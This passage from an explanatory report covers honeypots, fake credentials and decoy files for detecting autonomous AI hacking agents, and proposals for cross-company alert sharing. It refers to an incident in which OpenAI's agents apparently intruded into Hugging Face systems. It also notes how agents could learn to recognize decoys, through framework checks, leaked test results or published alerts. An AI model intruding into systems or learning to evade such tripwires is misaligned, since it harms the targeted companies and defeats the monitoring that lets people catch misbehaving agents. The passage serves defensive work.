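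They expect decoys inside a company to cause almost no false alarms. This claim is more convincing for fake passwords than for fake files. They also cite the Tularosa trial as evidence that all 120 testers interacted with decoys, but according to the published results, only 60 testers faced any.

Field results are still sparse. By early 2026, Palisade Research's honeypots had recorded more than 21 million connection attempts and 14 possible AI agents, three of which passed both of its tests. Before the summer's incidents, Mittelsteadt and colleagues concluded that autonomous hacking agents existed but were not yet a significant force.

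Honeypots cost anywhere from a few thousand dollars for a simple, ready-made one to tens of millions for a large company's network of them. Much of the extra money pays for realistic systems in which defenders can watch an intruder at length. An AI developer has less need for such systems because it already has detailed records of its own agents. Fake passwords and files would give it most of the benefit for very little money.

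There are several objections to the proposal:

- **Recognition can spread quickly.** If someone adds a check for honeypots to a widely used agent framework, the software that connects a model to its tools, everyone who uses the framework gets it at once. Human intruders pass on such skills more slowly.
- **A honeypot can help an attacker.** If it shares a network or passwords with real systems, an intruder can use it to reach them.
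- **Intruders can plant false evidence.** Palo Alto Networks describes attackers who fed the web addresses of legitimate security companies into research honeypots, which led other defenders to block those companies.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest that defenders use their own agents to check whether a honeypot looks real. This check would be especially informative for a developer, because it could use copies of the model it wants to catch. The developer would have to keep the results out of training data and shared channels, or later copies could learn from them to recognize the decoys.

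### Sharing alerts between companies

Hugging Face and OpenAI each had part of the evidence about the July attack. When the companies compared notes on July 20, Hugging Face, which had detected the intrusion about a week earlier, reported that the name of OpenAI's package server had appeared in its investigation. A system for matching such records might have identified the source several days sooner, while OpenAI's agents were still running.

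Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose two ways to share this kind of information. The first is a common standard for public alerts about attacks by AI agents. They complain that existing reports appear months apart or long after the event, and often omit the exact version of the model. The new alerts would focus on how agents behave and which tools they use, because agents can easily change their internet addresses and code. Computers could read the alerts directly, which matters if an attack can spread through a company in 13 hours.

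The second is an international exchange where AI developers and cloud companies would pool signs of misconduct. Its model is the Global Signal Exchange, which Google launched in 2024 to combat online fraud. That exchange has grown from 40 million signals to more than 700 million, and about 60% of those it shares are new to the companies that receive them. These figures show that competitors will share data on a large scale, but not how much fraud the sharing prevented. A fraudulent web address is also easier to match than a pattern of behavior that varies from one agent to the next.

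Companies may decline to take part, as some have with earlier schemes for sharing security information. Attackers and AI agents with internet access can also read public alerts. An alert that describes how a company caught one group of agents could help the next group avoid the same tripwire, so the company may need to replace its decoys before publishing the details.
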